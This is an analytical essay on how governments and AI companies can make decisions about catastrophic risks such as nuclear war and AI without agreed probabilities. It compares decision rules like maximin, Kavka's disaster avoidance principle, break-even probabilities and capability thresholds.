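Governments have to decide whether to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, and companies whether to release a new AI model, whether or not anyone can supply a probability. Critics of the estimates therefore need some other way to choose. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* points out that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on how much we know about likelihoods. We may have numbers, we may know only that one outcome is likelier than another, or we may know neither. Many people who reject Gross's 2 percent still know that some outcomes are likelier than others, and a rule designed for complete ignorance would make no use of that knowledge.

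### Closing off pathways

Brookings recommends a "possibilistic approach", in which planners accept that nuclear war might happen without estimating how likely it is. They describe the pathways that could lead to it and try to close them or make them less attractive. In Ukraine in 2022, this meant reducing what Putin might hope to gain from a limited nuclear strike. Western leaders were to keep assuring him that they did not seek to overthrow his regime, while hinting that their aims might change if he used a nuclear weapon.

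A planner who refuses to rank pathways by likelihood must set priorities by other criteria, such as how bad the outcome would be, how little it costs to close a pathway, or how many pathways a measure closes. These criteria can work well for a measure like a hotline between leaders, which costs little and could stop a false alarm, an accident or a misread military exercise from escalating. They work less well when closing one pathway may open another. The hint about Putin's regime might deter him from using a nuclear weapon, or it might convince him that his survival was already at stake, so anyone who recommends it must think the first effect is larger.

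Brookings does rank pathways. It considers a strike to demonstrate resolve more likely than one to win a battle, and it advises planners to concentrate on the "most salient" pathways. These judgements are reasonable, but they are still judgements of likelihood. The Carnegie Endowment's participants ranked the steps to all-out war more systematically, which required conditional probabilities.

The sociologist Lee Clarke, who popularised possibilistic thinking, makes a more modest claim for it. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) says that worst-case thinking puts consequences ahead of probabilities, but in *An Interview with Lee Clarke* he says that it should balance probabilistic thinking. His later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, does not ignore likelihood either. Clarke gives the example of life insurance, which people sensibly buy although they will probably not die today. But whether it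 is sensible to buy depends on the price. A parent who would pay $30 a month for a policy might refuse it at $3,000, because the chance of dying soon is too small to justify the cost.

Clarke's advice on preparing for disasters depends less on probabilities. He wants governments to move resources to the local level, because neighbours and colleagues are the first to help. These preparations would be useful after a flood, an epidemic or a single nuclear explosion, so nobody has to decide which is most likely. They would do nothing about human extinction. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to secure models against theft and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures close some pathways to catastrophe, and nobody has to estimate p(doom) to adopt them. A government that can afford only some of them still has to choose which.

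### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. During the Cold War, the worst outcome of keeping a nuclear deterrent was an all-out war between the superpowers. If one side gave up its nuclear weapons, the worst outcome was arguably domination by the other. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) reports in *The Ethics of the Bomb* that most of his students thought all-out nuclear war would be worse for most of the world than Soviet domination. For anyone who agrees, maximin recommends disarmament, even if the chance of war were one in a billion and domination were certain. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that looking only at the best and worst cases ignores how likely each is.

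Maximin can also give no answer. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in the lives of millions. If the worst result of continuing is extinction and the worst result of slowing down is that delay, maximin favours slowing down. But an opponent can reply that a slowdown might let a less careful developer take the lead, or leave humanity without a tool that could have stopped an engineered plague. Both options could then end in extinction, and maximin cannot choose between them.

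In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because each side draws on only some of the possible effects. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that deciding what counts as possible can matter as much as the choice of decision rule. Adding a far-fetched scenario to the list of possibilities can reverse a maximin decision, even if there is no evidence for the scenario.

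In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. It gives each option the score

β × (value of the best case) + (1 − β) × (value of the worst case)

and chooses the highest. Suppose, with invented values, that building very powerful AI could turn out anywhere between −100 and +100, and not building it anywhere between −20 and 0. The scores are 200β − 100 and 20β − 20, so the rule favours building if β is above 0.44. The number β looks like a probability, but it measures the chooser's optimism, and no evidence about AI bears on it. Two officials who agreed on every fact could make opposite decisions, and neither could show the other to be mistaken.

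### Kavka's rule for two disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence with a rule based on comparative likelihoods. He saw a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower. His disaster avoidance principle favours the option that makes a disaster of either kind least likely. If war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, a superpower may keep its deterrent, even though nobody can put a number on either risk.

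This ranking is not enough when one disaster is much worse than the other. Suppose the chance of war under deterrence is 1 percent and the chance of domination after disarmament is 5 percent. Kavka's principle favours deterrence. But if war would be ten times as bad as domination, the expected loss under deterrence is twice that under disarmament. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that opponents of deterrence argued this way, since nuclear war would harm many future generations and Soviet rule might be temporary. Utilitarians also disagreed with one another. According to Lackey, in *Immoral Risks*, deterrence "stood condemned" on utilitarian grounds, the same grounds on which Kavka had found it permissible.

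Lackey also objected that Kavka treated giving up nuclear weapons as if it meant giving up all weapons. A country that kept strong conventional forces would be harder to dominate, so even Kavka's ranking of the two likelihoods is open to dispute.

A government deciding whether to slow its own AI companies may see a similar choice. It could lose control of AI developed in haste, or it could fall under the power of a rival that did not slow down. Under Kavka's principle, it should choose whichever course makes disaster less likely. Comparing the two risks is easier than estimating p(doom), but informed people disagree about the comparison too.

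### Goodin's preference for certainty

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin reprints his 1985 argument that deterrence should not rest on unreliable probabilities. He wrote that people could claim, at most, that deterrence would probably prevent war, and he thought no statistics, theory or expert judgement could support that "probably". Strategists could not even agree whether cruise missiles or defences in space made war more or less likely. Relying on deterrence therefore meant "playing the odds without knowing the odds".

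Goodin proposed sorting outcomes into the impossible, the possible and the certain. He argued that when people can judge what is possible but not how probable it is, they should make terrible outcomes impossible wherever they can. He thought the United States could do this by giving up its nuclear weapons and keeping only defensive conventional forces, because no credible scenario would then lead the Soviet Union to launch a full-scale nuclear attack on it.

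The argument allows only coarse trade-offs between avoiding nuclear war and other goals. A government can ask how much freedom from tyranny would justify making nuclear war possible when it could be impossible, but not how much would justify a slightly higher risk of war, because Goodin thinks nobody can measure the increase. If avoiding all-out war matters at least as much as every competing goal combined, then on this argument the country should disarm. Disarming completely secures the most important goal, and the country can still pursue the others to some extent, for example by defending itself with conventional weapons.

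The weak point in Goodin's argument is the word "impossible". He means that nobody can construct a credible scenario, and he grants in a footnote that credibility comes in degrees that belong to ordinary probability. So his certainty is great confidence that a probability is close to zero. The historian Marc Trachtenberg told him that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every atomic bomb it had on the Soviet Union. Goodin replied that it would have done so only in response to an overwhelming Soviet invasion of Europe, which a purely defensive country could not launch. This reply is fair, but it depends on a judgement about how leaders would behave, as does the case for deterrence.

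His conclusion also assumes only two vast nuclear arsenals. If there were more, all but one of their owners would have to disarm before all-out war became impossible. The same problem is harder with AI. If one company or country stops building powerful AI, catastrophe remains possible while others continue. Goodin's reasoning could support a worldwide ban that nobody could evade, but it doesn't apply to a partial ban, which would only change the probability.

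### How quickly missiles should be ready to fire

None of these rules can settle how quickly a country's missiles should be ready to fire. On high alert, missiles can be launched before an attack destroys them, so a surprise attack is less tempting. But leaders also have less time to discover that an alarm is false, and an accidental or unauthorised launch is easier. Baum argues that only a quantitative comparison can resolve this trade-off. Maximin gives no answer because the worst outcome is all-out war at either alert level, and Goodin's rule gives none because war remains possible at both. Kavka's principle applies, but using it requires knowing which alert level makes war less likely.

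Comparing high and low alert does not require an annual probability of nuclear war. Suppose that high alert raises the annual chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and that a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started deliberately. High alert is then worthwhile only if it lowers the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. Because it cannot lower that chance below zero, someone who thinks the annual chance of a deliberate attack on low alert is below 0.2 percent should choose low alert, however well high alert deters.

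There is little evidence even for this comparison. Baum describes a 1985 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and J. E. Neu, who compared the chance that America's warning and command systems would cause a launch on a false alarm with the chance that they would fail to report a real attack. The false alarm was by far the larger danger in their model, but they acknowledged that they had chosen their inputs arbitrarily. Baum thinks the finding may have no bearing on the real world.

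A government can sometimes reduce the trade-off by changing its options. If enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, for example on submarines at sea, it can deter that attack without being ready to launch its other missiles within minutes. Keeping those missiles on low alert then weakens deterrence very little, and the government needs to know much less about the size of either risk.

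An AI company faces a similar choice when it has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Releasing the model would help defenders repair their systems, but it would also help attackers break into them. The company could make the trade-off easier in the same way, by giving defenders access first. The right length for that head start still depends on how fast each side would work.

### A break-even probability

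Conventional cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability. When nobody can supply the probability of a catastrophe, analysts may leave the catastrophe out, which has the same effect as setting its probability to zero. Farber warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) that this can seriously skew the result, and gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify.

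One approach is to ask how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a measure costs C a year and cuts the annual probability p of a loss L by a fraction r. It pays for itself if p × r × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C/(rL). If the measure costs $10 billion a year and cuts the risk of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth, it pays for itself when the annual probability is above 0.1 percent.

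| Annual probability of the loss | Expected saving per year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$9 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 0 |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | +$40 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | +$90 billion |
| 5% | $500 billion | +$490 billion |

If the probability is known only to lie between 0.01 and 1 percent, the estimate cannot settle whether to adopt the measure, because the break-even point falls inside that range. A range of 0.5 to 5 percent is enough to decide, despite spanning a factor of ten, because all of it lies above the break-even point. For nuclear war, someone who accepts a range of 0.1 to 3 percent should adopt the measure, or at worst be indifferent to it. Scholars whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty can therefore still agree on what to do.

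The calculation also depends on r, which can be as uncertain as p. If the measure cuts the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 1 percent. If it increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI, no probability would justify it. A comment on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* considers an action with a 50 percent chance of doing great good and a 50 percent chance of doing half as much harm. The expected result is positive, but it would be negative if the chance of doing good were below one third. The commenter thinks it would be a mistake to bet heavily on the 50 percent figure when it is only a guess, and wants people to consider how much further analysis might change it.

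### When the range includes the break-even point

A decision maker whose range runs from 0.01 to 1 percent could try to reduce it to a single figure. Baum quotes a hypothetical example in which one adviser tells an American president that the chance of an incoming attack is 20 percent and another says 30 percent. The president trusts them equally and settles on 25 percent. But the result depends on the weights. If each factor of ten between 0.01 and 1 percent gets equal weight, the mean is about 0.2 percent, which is high enough to justify the measure. If the lowest value gets 95 percent of the weight and the highest gets 5 percent, the mean is 0.06 percent, which is too low to justify it.

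Someone who has no basis for the weights can keep the whole range and choose the option whose worst expected result is best. This differs from maximin, which compares outcomes and ignores probability. Without the measure, the worst expected loss is 1 percent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion a year. With it, the worst expected loss is $900 billion plus the $10 billion cost, or $910 billion, so someone following this rule would adopt the measure.

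Under this rule, only the top of the range matters here. If the 1 percent came from one alarmed adviser, that adviser has in effect made the decision. The same measure would also be adopted at a cost of $80 billion, because $980 billion is still less than $1 trillion. The rule also doesn't help anyone whose range is very wide. As *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* notes, a regulator may know of no range of probabilities at all. If the top of the range is 100 percent, the rule would justify spending almost $10 trillion a year on this one measure.

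Another rule is to choose an option that does acceptably well across the whole range. Suppose an official will not risk wasting more than $10 billion a year, and will not pass up a net saving that could exceed $50 billion. If the measure costs $10 billion, adopting it wastes at most $9 billion, while rejecting it could forgo $90 billion, so the official adopts it. If it costs $80 billion, adopting it could waste $79 billion, while rejecting it forgoes at most $20 billion, so the official rejects it. The two limits are arbitrary, but they are choices about what the public should have to bear, so voters can debate them without knowing anything about missiles or AI.

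Both rules can be sensitive to the ends of the ranges in the launch-alert decision. Suppose the total annual chance of war is between 0.2 and 0.5 percent on high alert and between 0.1 and 0.6 percent on low alert. An official following the rule of the best worst result would choose high alert. If further study lowered the upper end for low alert from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, the same official would choose low alert, even though the two ranges would still mostly overlap. An official who would accept any chance below 0.7 percent would find both alert levels acceptable and would need some other reason to choose.

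### Testing AI policies at both ends

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, which amounts to testing each policy at the lowest probability in the range. The readers who replied that policies should also help if the risk is high wanted a test at the highest. The table applies both tests to two invented policies, again assuming a loss of $100 trillion.

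| Policy | Yearly cost and everyday benefit | Cut in the risk | Net benefit if the risk is negligible | Net benefit if the risk is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics | Costs $10 billion, saves $15 billion | 2% | +$5 billion | +$25 billion |
| Licences for the most powerful models | Costs $50 billion | 20% | −$50 billion | +$150 billion |

The defences pass both tests, so a government can adopt them without an agreed probability. But if it adopted only the defences, it would leave 98 percent of the risk in place. If the true figure is 1 percent a year, the licences are worth six times as much. A policy that passes the test at the bottom of the range is therefore safe to start with, but it may not be enough.

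*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also recommends making governments more responsive to new evidence. A legislature could fund the defences now and prepare a licensing scheme that takes effect only if AI systems reach a certain level of ability or cause a certain amount of harm. This limits unnecessary regulation if the risk turns out to be low. But it works only if a warning arrives in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

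### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly chosen triggers based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon, beyond which a company must add safeguards before continuing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk or other means.

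Other industries often limit the risk itself. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Few estimates of the risk from nuclear war would meet the one-in-a-million standard. A 1 percent annual chance of a war that killed one person in ten would give the average person a one in 1,000 chance of death a year, a thousand times that level.

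Between the two British limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the break-even example, a measure that costs ten times its expected saving might fail that test, but nobody could estimate the expected saving without a rough probability.

Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold is better in principle than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm people care about. But they also think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If it expects ten groups a year to try, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than one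 in 100,000. The company would then have to work out which abilities would raise the chance by that much.

Every number in that chain is uncertain. If a hundred groups would try instead of ten, for example, the limit for each should be a tenth as high. Setting a capability threshold therefore still requires judging likelihoods, but the judgement is made earlier, before a company has a finished model to sell and a reason to call its risk acceptable. A risk threshold can also be set in advance, but a company could still get below it by producing a conveniently low estimate. Adjusting test results is harder, though not impossible.

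Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause great harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so, which is a form of possibilistic planning. They warn that this approach can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to a model, or society may have strengthened its defences. It can also make them too lax if the company overlooks a pathway, as the American planners of 1962 overlooked the Soviet submarines' nuclear torpedoes.

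The European Union's AI Act uses an even more indirect measure, the amount of computation used in training. It treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues approve of computing power as a first filter, because it is easy to measure early, but not as a way to decide whether a model is safe. The act also requires safety measures to reflect the severity and probability of the risks, so developers in Europe must still judge likelihood.

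Arms control treaties have long set similar limits on capabilities, restricting the number or range of missiles instead of the probability of war. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model's abilities are harder to verify, especially once the model reaches the top of the available tests, as Anthropic's models have in automated research. A company in that position can treat the threshold as crossed and add the safeguards without estimating a probability. To continue without them, it has to argue that harm is unlikely.
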